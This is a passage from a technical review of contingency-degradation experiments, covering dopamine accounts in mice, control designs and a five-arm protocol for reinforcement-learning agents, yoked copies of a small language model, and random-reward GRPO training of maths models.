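Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as partly interchangeable. Animals often generalise between two cues that lead to the same reward. In the signalled group every reward still followed some odour, so a general association between odours and water would survive and protect responding to odour A. Unsignalled water would weaken both this general association and the specific one between odour A and water. Jeong and colleagues point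 out that Qian's mice learned to respond to odour C quickly, as this explanation requires. The neural networks' activity after odour C was also nearly identical to their activity after odour A, which gives the explanation some support.

Jeong and colleagues also report results that are hard to explain on the opposing view. They taught mice that two tones each led to sugar water half the time, then stopped rewarding the first tone. During this phase, some mice heard only that tone, while others also heard the second tone, which still led to reward. Later, when both tones were rewarded again, the mice that had heard only the first tone relearned it within a few trials. The others took about as long as they had originally, and 40% of them never recovered the response.

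In another group, the rewards with the second tone did not begin until more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone, and relearning was still slow. This fits the idea that each reward without the first tone weakens the memory that that tone comes before reward. The kind of network that Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference in relearning.

With generalisation added, the retrospective account can cover both sets of results, but Jeong and colleagues added it after seeing a result that the original model predicted incorrectly. Two changes to the odour experiment would help to separate the explanations. The first is to continue training well beyond five sessions. Jeong and colleagues think generalisation delays the loss of the specific association but does not prevent it, so they would expect the signalled group to lick less eventually. The TD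 account predicts no such fall. The second change is to shorten the interval between odour C and water. The TD account predicts that this would weaken the protection, because the water would lose less value over the wait.

### Learning or performance

A mouse may lick less without having revised its estimate of what the odour predicts. Odour A led to water equally often in all three groups, so its value, meaning the reward that follows it, stayed the same while licking changed. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from the odour experiment and concluded that dopamine also affects licking directly.

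On the last day of initial training, when the mice already knew what odour A meant, they licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to it (mean correlation 0.33 across 14 animals). Noise in the mouse's sense of smell could produce a similar pattern by changing value and dopamine together, so Hennig and colleagues also looked at spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when no odour was present. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after those peaks during initial training and in the phase with unsignalled water, but not reliably in the phase with signalled water. They suggest that the animal's expectation of reward controls whether dopamine directly affects licking.

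If that is right, unsignalled water may reduce licking partly because odour A produces a smaller burst of dopamine at that moment. Most reinforcement-learning agents have no equivalent, because they use the TD error to update their weights in training but not to choose the next action. An agent with frozen weights could not show this part of the effect, and a learning agent could show it only through weight updates.

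### Designing the cue for an artificial agent

An animal can hear a tone and receive food within the same second, but an agent that gets one observation per step needs the cue at least one step before the reward, and this delay changes the schedule. For example, an agent in a simulated room earns an immediate reward on 10% of steps with a press. On 10% of steps without a press, the program schedules a free reward for five steps later, and a lamp stays lit until it arrives. The unsignalled agent's free rewards need the same five-step delay without the lamp, or the two groups will differ in timing as well as in warning. The experimenter must also count rewards over a window longer than five steps, or the calculation will miss the free rewards produced by not pressing, and ΔP will look positive when it is zero.

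On this schedule, the lamp doesn't change the value of either action. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward five steps away is worth 0.95 of an immediate one. If the schedule runs as usual while the lamp is lit, a press is therefore worth 0.10 and not pressing 0.095 in both groups. An agent that has accurately learned the long-run value of each action has the same slight reason to press with or without the lamp.

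A difference between the groups would suggest that the agent credits rewards to the context, or that unpredicted rewards disturb its learning. Equal falls in pressing would be consistent with accurate action values, but satiation or a higher reward rate could also cause them. The signalled group therefore can't replace a comparison agent that has an intact contingency and receives the same amount of reward.

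The absence of a difference is informative only if the lamp worked as a signal. The lamp has to appear in the agent's observations and remain detectable after any preprocessing, such as shrinking the image. The agent also has to learn what the lamp means before the test. The experimenter can teach this in sessions with no lever, as Dickinson and colleagues did when they gave rats signalled food with the lever withdrawn. If the agent's weights will be frozen, this training has to happen first, because a lamp the agent has never seen carries no information and might disrupt its behaviour just because it is unfamiliar. If the agent estimates value, the experimenter can check whether the estimate rises when the lamp comes on and whether the TD error stays close to zero when the signalled reward arrives. For other agents, the experimenter can test whether the network's internal activity predicts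 the reward once the lamp is lit.

Matching a cue's duration to that in an animal experiment won't reproduce its effect in a trained agent. In the simulations of Qian and colleagues, water delivered 3.5 seconds after the odour began was discounted by about three quarters at odour onset. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward would have to be about 136 steps away to be discounted as much. An experimenter testing the TD explanation should vary the lead time rather than use a single short one.

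The lamp may also affect pressing, so the unsignalled agent should see a lamp just as often. *Effects of signaled reward in instrumental conditioning* (Tarpy and Roberts, 1985) used this kind of control, giving one group of rats a brief cue between a successful response and its reward and the other group brief cues at random times. In the 1,000-step example with 400 presses, the signalled agent sees about 60 lamps. If the unsignalled agent sees 60 at random times, about six will happen to come exactly five steps before a reward, no more than for any other 60 steps.

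The number of free rewards depends on how often the signalled agent presses, so the experimenter has to take the number of lamp presentations from that agent's record. If the agents have already learned that the lamp signals reward, the unsignalled agent may stop pressing when the lamp comes on at random and wait for a reward that doesn't come. Using two lamps avoids this. In preliminary training, both agents learn that a blue lamp signals free reward and a green one signals nothing. During the test, the signalled agent sees the blue lamp before its free rewards and the unsignalled agent sees the green one at random times. Swapping the colours in half the runs controls for any effect of colour.

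The cue must also be unlike anything that prompts the trained action. An abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club describes pigeons that could earn food only by waiting more than six seconds before pecking a lit key. When the light was a good predictor of food, the birds pecked so readily that they obtained food on only about 5% of trials. Yoked birds that received the same lights and food also pecked at a high rate, although their pecks did not produce food, so the cue for food had itself come to prompt pecking. An agent might likewise press more because a lamp beside the lever resembles something that accompanied rewarded presses in training, and the experimenter could mistake the extra pressing for protection by the signal. The lamp should therefore look different from the lever, sit away from it and never have been lit while the agent was learning to press.

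Timing can cause the same confusion when a lamp lights up between a press and the reward the press earned. *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance* found that, in people, a signal in that gap competed with the action when the outcome followed after two seconds but helped when the delay was longer. Earned rewards in the simulated room arrive immediately, so no lamp can light up between the press and the reward.

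The agent can still press while the lamp is lit for a free reward. Disabling the lever during those steps would make the lamp a signal that pressing is useless, so it is better to leave the lever working and exclude those steps from the comparison. For the unsignalled agent, the experimenter should exclude the same five steps before each free reward, along with any steps when its green lamp is lit. To keep the excluded time equal, the experimenter should then remove an equal number of randomly chosen steps from the signalled agent's record.

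## Reward rate, satiation and context in reinforcement-learning agents

A rat keeps learning during a degradation test, so it can discover that the lever has stopped working, but an artificial agent may be unable to. Artificial agents also don't get full or sit in a test chamber, so an experimenter has to work out which features of the agent and its environment could act like fullness or a change of surroundings.

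### What the agent can detect

Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust an agent's weights, the numbers that determine what it does in each situation. Many agents run with frozen weights once training ends, and reward is then recorded but no longer affects them. Suppose a frozen agent chooses each action from the current image alone. If the lever stops working but the image stays the same, the agent will keep pressing at the same rate. It would do so whether it had learned to seek coins or just to press, so its persistence is not evidence for either.

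*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes trained agents that ran in altered environments without further learning, so they could not respond to a change in reward. Separate statistical tests monitored their rewards for a decline.

A frozen agent can adapt if it has memory and receives its rewards, or the visible outcomes, as inputs. One of the agents in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* chose between two options that led to different places. One place was rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. The agent received its previous action and reward as inputs and carried information from trial to trial. Its weights changed only at the end of each 100-trial episode, yet its choice on one trial depended on whether the previous trial was rewarded. It had learned to use this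 information over 16,000 episodes in which the reward probabilities kept changing.

Training only with a working lever gives an agent with the same inputs no incentive to learn this. Before interpreting persistence in a frozen agent, an experimenter should check that the agent passes an easier test, such as switching levers within an episode when the other lever starts to produce rewards.

A learning agent can adapt by updating its weights, but old experience may slow it down. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* points out that running statistics and a store of past experience that the algorithm replays can also carry over from training. If the store holds the last 100,000 steps, then after 10,000 steps of degradation, nine tenths of its contents still come from when the lever worked. The experimenter should copy the statistics and the store to both agents along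 with the weights, and run the test long enough for the old experience to leave the store.

If a learning agent also has memory, the experimenter can clear the memory after the test to find out why pressing fell. If pressing recovers immediately, the cause was something in memory. If it stays low, the cause is a change in the agent's weights.

### The reward signal and the visible outcome

A pellet is both what the rat sees and what rewards it. For an artificial agent, the coin on the screen and the reward of 1 are separate, and an experimenter can disconnect either from the lever. Which of them to replay to a yoked agent depends on the question:

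| Question | Agent needed | What to replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does pressing depend on the reward it brings? | Learning | Coin and reward together |
| Does pressing depend on the coin it brings? | Frozen, with memory and with coins in its observations | Coin (the reward is irrelevant unless it is an input) |
| Can the sight of a coin maintain pressing without reward? | Learning | Reward only, while presses still produce coins |

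For a learning agent, the natural default is to replay the coin and the reward together. If presses still produce coins but the reward arrives at other times, the experimenter has changed the relationship between coin and reward as well as the one between press and reward, because the coin no longer predicts reward.

Some agents also generate their own rewards. In *Did I do that?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) trained a network to identify which changes in the environment an agent had caused, by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They used the network's output as an extra reward to encourage exploration. A bonus like this rewards an agent for having control, so disconnecting the agent's lever removes part of the bonus. Replaying the partner's coins then no longer makes the two agents' total rewards equal. The experimenter should switch the bonus off during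 the test or record it as part of the reward.

### Counterparts of satiation

An agent trained on a plain sum of rewards never gets full, but in some environments agents have needs that food can satisfy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a world in which an agent's satiety and hydration fall over time and rise when it eats different kinds of bean. By default, one kind adds 3 points of satiety on a scale from −100 to 100. If satiety can't rise above 100, a full agent gains nothing from another bean, and free beans could reduce its pressing as free pellets could reduce a rat's.

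Separate needs also make the two-outcome design meaningful, because they give the agent a reason to treat outcomes that meet different needs as different. An experimenter could have the agent press for beans that raise satiety, then compare free beans of the same kind with free beans that raise hydration.

A limit on what an agent can carry is a cruder form of satiation. If the agent can hold only one coin and gets a free one, a successful press adds nothing until the agent spends that coin, so it may press less.

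Other designs reduce the payoff of repeated *actions*. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), an evaluator gives a household agent less credit for actions similar to those it has already taken, which prevents loops such as repeatedly cleaning a clean table. Yoking can't equalise this effect because it depends on each agent's own behaviour. The contingent agent loses more credit if it presses 900 times and its partner presses 300 times. The experimenter should turn this feature off during the test.

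When episodes end on reward, the number of presses per episode can change even if the agent's behaviour doesn't. Suppose each episode ends at the first reward or after 100 steps, and the agent presses on 40% of steps. If each press brings reward with probability 0.10 and other steps bring none, the average episode lasts about 25 steps and contains about 10 presses. If every step brings reward with probability 0.10, the average episode lasts about 10 steps and contains about four presses, roughly 60% fewer, although the agent still presses on 40% of steps.

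Measuring the rate of pressing per step avoids this mistake, and running a continuous session avoids the early endings. The agent also should not be able to restart the environment, because that would leave it some control over its situation after its lever has stopped working. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared simulated tasks with fixed rules for resets to versions in which the agent could trigger resets itself. In a few cases, the same algorithm reached a higher reward rate when it controlled the resets.

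### Reward rate inside the learning algorithm

The overall reward rate can affect learning even when the agent has no needs to satisfy. Some algorithms divide each reward by the recent standard deviation of rewards, which keeps updates similar in size across tasks. In the 1,000-step example, with 40 earned rewards, the standard deviation of reward per step is about 0.20, so each reward of 1 becomes about 5.1. Adding free rewards to bring the total to 100 raises the standard deviation to 0.30, and each reward becomes 3.3. The agent then learns about a third less from a successful press, even though the press produces the same reward.

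Most policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, also compare reward with a baseline. The baseline may be an estimate of the current situation's value or a running average of reward over the whole session. If free rewards raise the average from 0.04 to 0.10 per step while the baseline is still 0.04, everything the agent does looks better than expected until the baseline rises to match. If two rooms share a baseline, free reward in one can make everything the agent does in the other look worse than average for a while.

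Yoking removes most of these differences, because two copies that receive the same rewards have nearly the same standard deviation and average reward. This is not true of an agent given extra free rewards and its comparison agent.

### Why the action needs a cost

A policy-gradient agent can have perfect information about a broken lever and still go on pressing it. After each step, the basic algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

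(r − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, r is the reward and b is the baseline. ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. If actions affect later rewards, r stands for all the reward that follows.

Suppose that neither the reward nor the baseline depends on which action the agent takes in a given state. The average update is then the average of (r − b) multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(a|s). Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, the second average is the sum of π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) over all actions, which equals the sum of ∇π(a|s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum doesn't change when the weights do, and its gradient is zero. Therefore

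E[(r − b) ∇ log π(a|s)] = 0

Nothing in the average update pushes the agent to press less. Random updates may change how often it presses, but they favour neither action.

For an agent with two actions, the average update to the log-odds of pressing is

π(1 − π) × (average reward after a press − average reward after resting)

where π is the probability of pressing. Suppose an agent presses on 90% of steps. While the lever works, each press brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.10, or 0.09 per step on average, so the matched free schedule delivers a reward on 9% of steps whatever the agent does. The agent may also pay a cost of 0.02 for each press.

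| Condition | Average reward after a press | Average reward after resting | Average update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lever works, cost 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | +0.0072 |
| Free rewards, no cost | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Free rewards, cost 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.0018 |
| No rewards, no cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards, cost 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.0018 |

If pressing has no cost, its rate does not systematically fall, even in extinction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the policy is this one log-odds value, and the baseline equals the average reward. After 100,000 steps of free reward with no cost for pressing, the agent would still press on about 87% to 92% of steps in most runs. An experimenter might call this agent insensitive to contingency, although the algorithm does not train it to stop.

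With a penalty of 0.02, pressing falls from 90% to 50% in about 66,000 steps on average. An agent that starts at 99% takes about 541,000 steps, more than eight times as long, because it rarely rests, so it has few chances to learn that resting is better. More training can therefore slow the response to degradation without a separate habit system, because it leaves the agent pressing on almost every step.

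The penalty for pressing has to be smaller than the expected reward from a press in training, or the agent won't learn to press. Halving the penalty doubles the time pressing takes to fall. The penalty also has to apply to both the contingent and yoked agents, since the contingent agent is used to test whether the reward from a working lever outweighs it.

Some algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its choices and can act like a hidden penalty on pressing. For an agent that presses 90% of the time, a bonus with a common weight of 0.01 has the same average effect as a penalty of about 0.022 per press. Pressing will therefore fall when reward is free, even if pressing carries no penalty. The bonus lowers pressing only to 50%, whereas an actual penalty would keep lowering it.

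Agents that estimate the value of each action behave differently. If such an agent samples both actions often enough, it learns that both are worth 0.09 under the free schedule. If it chooses actions in proportion to their estimated values, its pressing falls to 50% when pressing carries no penalty. If it always chooses the action with the higher estimate, it keeps pressing until the estimate for resting rises to match the one for pressing, which requires it to rest occasionally. The experimenter therefore has to calculate what the particular algorithm should do before counting continued pressing as insensitivity.

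Schulz included a penalty in an experiment that yoked copies of a small language model. The model gave two answers in a row, each A or B, and had already learned to answer B and then A. The contingent copy received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 for that sequence and with probability 0.1 for any other. The yoked copy received its partner's rewards whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 for opening with B, which stood in for the effort of pressing a panel. Schulz notes that without this penalty the yoked copy's answers would have had no consequences, so it could not have shown the decline in pressing seen in dogs.

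Over eight pairs, the contingent copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes and the yoked copies in 634. The yoked copies answered A twice in 2,369 episodes, which avoided the penalty. The penalty may not be the only reason they did this, because every update also trained both copies to answer A and then B in a second game, which may have made them more likely to start with A in the first. Still, the result matches the calculation's prediction for an action that carries a penalty and no longer affects reward.

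### Context and unfamiliar surroundings

A trained agent's context is whatever stays the same or changes predictably in its observations or memory during the test. In a policy-gradient agent, the value baseline acts much like the chamber in the Rescorla–Wagner model, because free rewards raise the baseline and leave less credit for a press.

Position is part of the context if the agent can move, as in the key-and-chest mazes. Keeping the agent in one spot with a fixed view holds that part of the context constant.

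Time can also be part of the context, since many environments show the agent how many steps remain. If the experimenter replays the same recording in every episode, with rewards for example at steps 17, 30 and 64, a yoked agent that sees the step count can learn when rewards will arrive. The contingent agent's rewards still come at unpredictable times, so the two agents differ in how well they can predict reward as well as in how much they control it. The experimenter can avoid this by using a new recording for every episode, or by hiding the counter in a continuous session.

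The altered environment may also disrupt behaviour just because it is unfamiliar. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games by editing the console's memory while the games ran. Most of the changes made the games easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stopped moving whenever the ball came towards the agent. Earlier work had shown that agents used the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was, and hiding that paddle or changing how it moved made them play worse.

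Delfosse and colleagues also had people practise the original games for 10 to 15 minutes before trying the altered versions. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in one. The deep-learning agents did much worse on most of the altered versions. Even IMPALA, which remained above human level on average, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

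During training, the agent may never have seen a coin appear while the lever was up, so a fall in pressing could come from this small change on the screen. Showing the agent free coins beforehand, with the lever removed, makes them familiar.

A frozen copy of the agent that has no memory and no reward input can't detect the loss of contingency. The experimenter can show this copy the observations that the yoked agent received. If it presses less than it did in training, the cause must be the altered appearance of the room.

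### The overtraining simulation

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* reports a simulation in which longer training slowed an agent's response to degradation, but the simulation did not match the reward rate. The agent chose between a "lever press" and "leisure". In the first phase, which lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, a press had a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and leisure always gave 0.1. In the second phase, which lasted 750 trials, a press never gave a reward and leisure still gave 0.1. The agent's weights continued to change throughout. The measure of persistence was the agent's probability of pressing at the end of the second phase.

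The second phase had no free rewards of 1, so it was closer to extinction than to contingency degradation. An agent that pressed on 90% of trials earned an average of 0.46 per trial in the first phase and could earn at most 0.1 in the second, a fall of at least 78%. The same paper reports an omission variant in which leisure gave a reward of either 0.1 or 1.1, with equal probability. This variant had large rewards for not pressing, but an agent that stopped pressing altogether earned an average of 0.6 per trial, more than it could have earned in training.

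*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the paper, also includes the simulation. Its text describes the rewards as independent of the action, but according to the figure caption, reward stopped. The methods in the earlier version match the caption.

A matched version would be easy to run. The experimenter could deliver the reward of 1 on 45% of second-phase trials whatever the agent did, and keep the 0.1 reward for leisure. An agent that pressed on 90% of trials would still get 0.46 per trial. Leisure would be worth 0.1 more than pressing, as in the published simulation, so the average policy-gradient update at any given rate of pressing would be the same.

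Longer training might therefore slow the response in the matched version as well. But random rewards would make the updates noisier, and the agent's optimiser, Adam, takes smaller steps in a consistent direction when updates are noisy. The agent would probably adjust more slowly than in the simulation, so 750 trials might not be enough.

The agent's design makes slow adjustment likely in either version. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the agent's acting policy close to a default policy, which copies what the agent usually does. When leisure is worth 0.1 more than pressing, the best trade-off between reward and penalty puts the log-odds of pressing one unit below the default's. If the default presses 95% of the time, the agent still presses about 87% of the time until the default changes. In the omission variant, where leisure is worth 0.6 more, the best trade-off is to press less than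 5% of the time. Moskovitz and colleagues found that removing the default policy weakened the effect of long training.

Evidence that animals and people show this effect is mixed. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, food arrived every 20 seconds unless a mouse pressed, which restarted the timer. Briefly trained mice cut their pressing, while overtrained mice kept pressing and received significantly less food, so the groups differed in reward as well as in training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which, after training, pressing began to reduce the chance of reward. People trained for three days cut their responding as much as people with less training did. Reproducing the overtraining effect therefore supports the model less than it would if the effect were reliable.

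Later work has come closer to parts of the matched test. Hennig and colleagues used temporal-difference learning to model contingency degradation, but for cues rather than actions. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) reports "learned helplessness" in some simulated agents that developed under adverse conditions. These agents stopped acting when they predicted that the bad outcomes of every available action would exceed their risk tolerance. They were responding to expected harm, not to losing control over a matched amount of reward.

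*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, including seven on agents that learn by trial and error. One of the seven called agents helpless when they were trapped among punishing outcomes, but compared them with agents of other designs instead of identical untrapped agents. Schulz's experiment matches rewards between identical copies, but has no signalled or different-outcome condition. No published experiment on a deep reinforcement-learning agent appears to combine all of these controls.

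### A five-arm protocol

The following protocol is a constructed example of such an experiment. The environment is one room with a fixed view, a lever, two lamps and a display that can show a coin or a gem. On each step the agent either presses the lever or rests. It keeps learning throughout, can't see a step counter and has no episodes. Each press gives a reward of −0.02, and each coin or gem gives a reward of 1.

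For the first 20,000 steps, the lever is absent and free coins and gems arrive equally often. A blue lamp comes on one step before half of these rewards, and a green lamp comes on at random. The lever then appears, and each press earns a coin with probability 0.10. Training stops when the agent has pressed on 90% of the last 1,000 steps. An agent whose policy is a single log-odds value, with a learning rate of 0.01 and an even initial chance of pressing, takes about 17,000 steps to reach this point.

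The experimenter then makes five copies of the agent, including its optimiser's statistics and any stored experience, and gives each copy a different random seed. Identical copies avoid Church's bias. The contingent copy runs first, so that its reward times are available for the others. Each copy runs for 100,000 steps in one of these conditions:

| Arm | Outcomes | Lamp | ΔP for reward | Expected pressing at the end |
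| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contingent | A press earns a coin with probability 0.10 | Green, at random | 0.10 | 99% |
| Yoked, unsignalled | A coin at each of the contingent copy's reward times | Green, at random | 0 | 20% |
| Yoked, signalled | The same coins at the same times | Blue, one step before each coin | 0 | 20% |
| Different outcome | At the same times, a coin if the agent is pressing and a gem if it is resting | Green, at random | 0 | 20% |
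| Extinction | None | Green, at random | 0 | 20% |

The green lamp comes on in 10% of steps, about as often as the blue one. The percentages in the last column are for the simple agent with one log-odds value, which doesn't respond to the lamps or to the difference between coins and gems. By chance, most runs of the unsignalled arm would fall between about 14% and 26%. A neural network might behave differently, so a short pilot should establish how long the test needs to be.

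In the different-outcome arm, ΔP for coins alone stays close to 0.10. If the agent presses more there than in the unsignalled arm, its pressing depends on the kind of outcome as well as the sum of its rewards.

The experimenter should repeat the unsignalled arm without the penalty for pressing. The simple agent should then stay at around 90%, and a clear decline would suggest an entropy bonus or some other pressure in the algorithm. The experimenter should also give a frozen copy the unsignalled agent's observations, to check whether their unfamiliarity has an effect.

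The log should allow the following checks:

- **Rewards.** The contingent, yoked and different-outcome copies should receive the same number at the same steps, about 9,700 each for the simple agent.
- **Costs.** The simple contingent agent ends with about 7,800 after costs and its unsignalled partner with about 8,500, because the partner presses less. The match therefore applies to rewards before costs, and any normalisation should use those figures.
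- **Obtained contingency.** In the first 5,000 steps, the simple yoked agent still presses about 90% of the time and rests on only about 500 steps. Its obtained ΔP has a standard error of about 0.014.
- **Internal estimates.** Besides the baseline's response to the blue lamp, the log should include the value of each action if the agent estimates it. The gap between pressing and resting shows whether the agent has learned that the lever no longer affects reward. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people gave a comparable answer after each block by rating how far their responses had caused or prevented reward, on a scale from −100 to 100.

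Copies of one trained agent share its training history, so the experimenter should train at least 20 agents from different random starting weights and treat the five copies of each agent as a single observation.

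## Yoked and random rewards in language-model training

Schulz's experiments on twin copies of a small language model are the closest published work to a degradation test with matched reward. Other researchers have trained larger models with random rewards, which also breaks the link between answer and reward. Those runs don't match the amount or timing of reward, but they show what else can change a model's behaviour when its rewards don't depend on what it does.

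### Twin copies with identical rewards

The first experiment used the two-answer game described earlier, in which only the contingent copy's rewards depended on answering B and then A. Schulz trained only 37.7 million of the roughly 0.6 billion weights in Qwen3-0.6B. The model learned the sequence from 128 updates on worked examples, and each copy then played 512 more games, in 64 updates of eight games each.

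Across the eight pairs, the contingent copies produced the learned sequence in 99% of games and the yoked copies in 15%. This is in effect a degradation result with matched reward, because both copies had learned the sequence and both received a reward in about 89% of games. The sequence declined only in the copies whose rewards no longer depended on it, so a change in the amount of reward can't explain the decline.

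The 0.2 penalty for opening with B contributed to this result. For a contingent copy, the learned sequence had a 0.9 chance of reward, so it was worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, while a sequence that opened with A was worth 0.1. For a yoked copy, a game that opened with B was worth about 0.69 and one that opened with A about 0.89. In roughly two fifths of the yoked copies' updates, all eight games were rewarded, so the games differed only in whether they incurred the penalty.

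The yoked copies' answers fit this explanation. At least 73% of their games still ended with A, as the learned sequence does, so they mostly changed only the answer that carried a penalty. The shared training on a second game may also have encouraged them to open with A, but it should have pushed their second answer towards B. A yoked arm without the penalty would show how far the sequence declines when nothing discourages it.

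### Effects on later learning

Schulz mainly wanted to know whether control over reward changes how fast a model learns something else. After the 64 updates, each copy kept only its weights; its prompt was cleared and its optimiser reset. It then trained on a new game with the answers X and Y. The new game rewarded one of the four possible sequences, with separate runs for each. A copy's gain was its average performance over 32 updates minus its performance before the first update.

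The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins, where a point is 0.01 of expected reward after costs, and they were ahead in all eight pairs. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so the contingent copies learned faster but ended at about the same level. Relearning the old sequence can't be the whole explanation, because when the new game rewarded giving the same answer twice, the contingent copies started behind but after four updates led by about 10 to 12 percentage points in the probability of the right sequence.

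The advantage was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight newly trained starting models, and 3.90 points in a model about three times as large. It was only 0.61 points when the new game rewarded the sequence that every copy had kept practising in the second game.

A difference between twins doesn't show which twin changed. Schulz therefore added copies that received no rewards and only the second-game updates that all copies shared. In another arm, Schulz trained copies to reproduce the contingent copies' answers in the same order, without the game-by-game rewards. The second experiment fixed the answers for both twins.

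| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval | What the comparison rules out or tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contingent minus yoked, first eight pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 | Rules out different rewards |
| Contingent minus no reward | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | Tests for a benefit of control |
| Yoked minus no reward | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | Tests for harm from lacking control |
| Replayed answers minus no reward | 3.35 | Not given | Tests for an effect of practice alone |
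| Contingent minus noncontingent, fixed answers | 8.67 | 7.71 to 9.45 | Rules out different answers and costs |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the copies with no reward, so the difference between yoked and contingent copies comes mostly from a benefit to the contingent ones. In the dog experiment, by contrast, the yoked dogs did worse than dogs with no previous shocks. But replaying the contingent copies' answers reproduced nearly nine tenths of the benefit. Much of the benefit could therefore come from practising one sequence repeatedly, which the contingent copies did because they controlled their rewards.

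In the second experiment, Schulz wrote every answer in advance and trained both twins on the same answers in the same order. Two of the eight games in each update contained B and then A. The contingent copy was rewarded for those two games, and its twin for two games chosen at random. ΔP for the sequence was therefore 1 for the contingent copy and 0 for its twin, although both received the same number of rewards in every update and no penalty for any answer.

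The learning algorithm compared each reward with the average of the other seven. A rewarded game scored 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and an unrewarded one scored 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. Both copies were trained with these same numbers and differed only in which games received them.

The new task required three answers in a row, with three options for each, and Schulz taught it by showing the correct sequence. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies' probability of giving that sequence rose by 8.67 percentage points more than their twins', and the contingent copy gained more in all 16 pairs. The contingent copies also started 2.92 points higher. The gain doesn't include that initial difference, but a higher starting probability can itself speed up the rise, and the second experiment can't separate the two effects.

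For the first experiment, Schulz used a linear approximation of each copy to separate the effect of its starting answers from the effect of its Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the weights changes the answers. The approximation combined the two and predicted the contingent copies' advantage before the new training began. The predicted advantage almost disappeared when Schulz gave both twins the starting model's Jacobian, and it reversed when the twins' Jacobians were swapped. The first phase of training had therefore changed how the copies responded to an update, as well as the answers they gave.

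The second experiment shows that the assignment of rewards can affect later learning even when the answers and the number of rewards are the same, but it is not a degradation test, because neither copy chose its answers. Schulz leaves open whether the effect requires rewards that depend on the answers or just updates that keep pushing in one direction. The replayed-answers arm gives some support to the second possibility, since those copies had no game-by-game rewards but practised almost the same sequence throughout. It is also unknown whether the results would hold for larger models, realistic tasks or rewarded behaviour that the model doesn't already know.

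### Random rewards on checkable problems

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions. The program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of reward in the group

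Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a coin toss determines each reward, a right answer is no more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, so ΔP is zero.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. The score rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 24.1 points with rewards for particular wrong answers. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

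These experiments didn't degrade a trained contingency, because the model had not first learned to answer correctly for reward. Shao and colleagues also tested models already trained with reinforcement learning, which is closer to a degradation test, but those models improved very little under nearly every reward, including correct ones.

Even so, the 21-point gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made with random rewards needs explaining. When reward is independent of the answer, the average update is zero, at least in the basic algorithm, so random rewards should only make a model's accuracy fluctuate.

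### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a fifth. A token with probability 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so its increases are never cut off. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even if the rewards are random.

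Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, compared with 28.0% of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the actual gain. Telling the model to start with Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same instruction lowered the score of a general-purpose Qwen model by 19.4 points, so the tendency to write code helps only some models.

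When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. Two of their three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which alone could explain the result. The third method only switched clipping off, and its results varied widely between runs, with some still reaching high accuracy.

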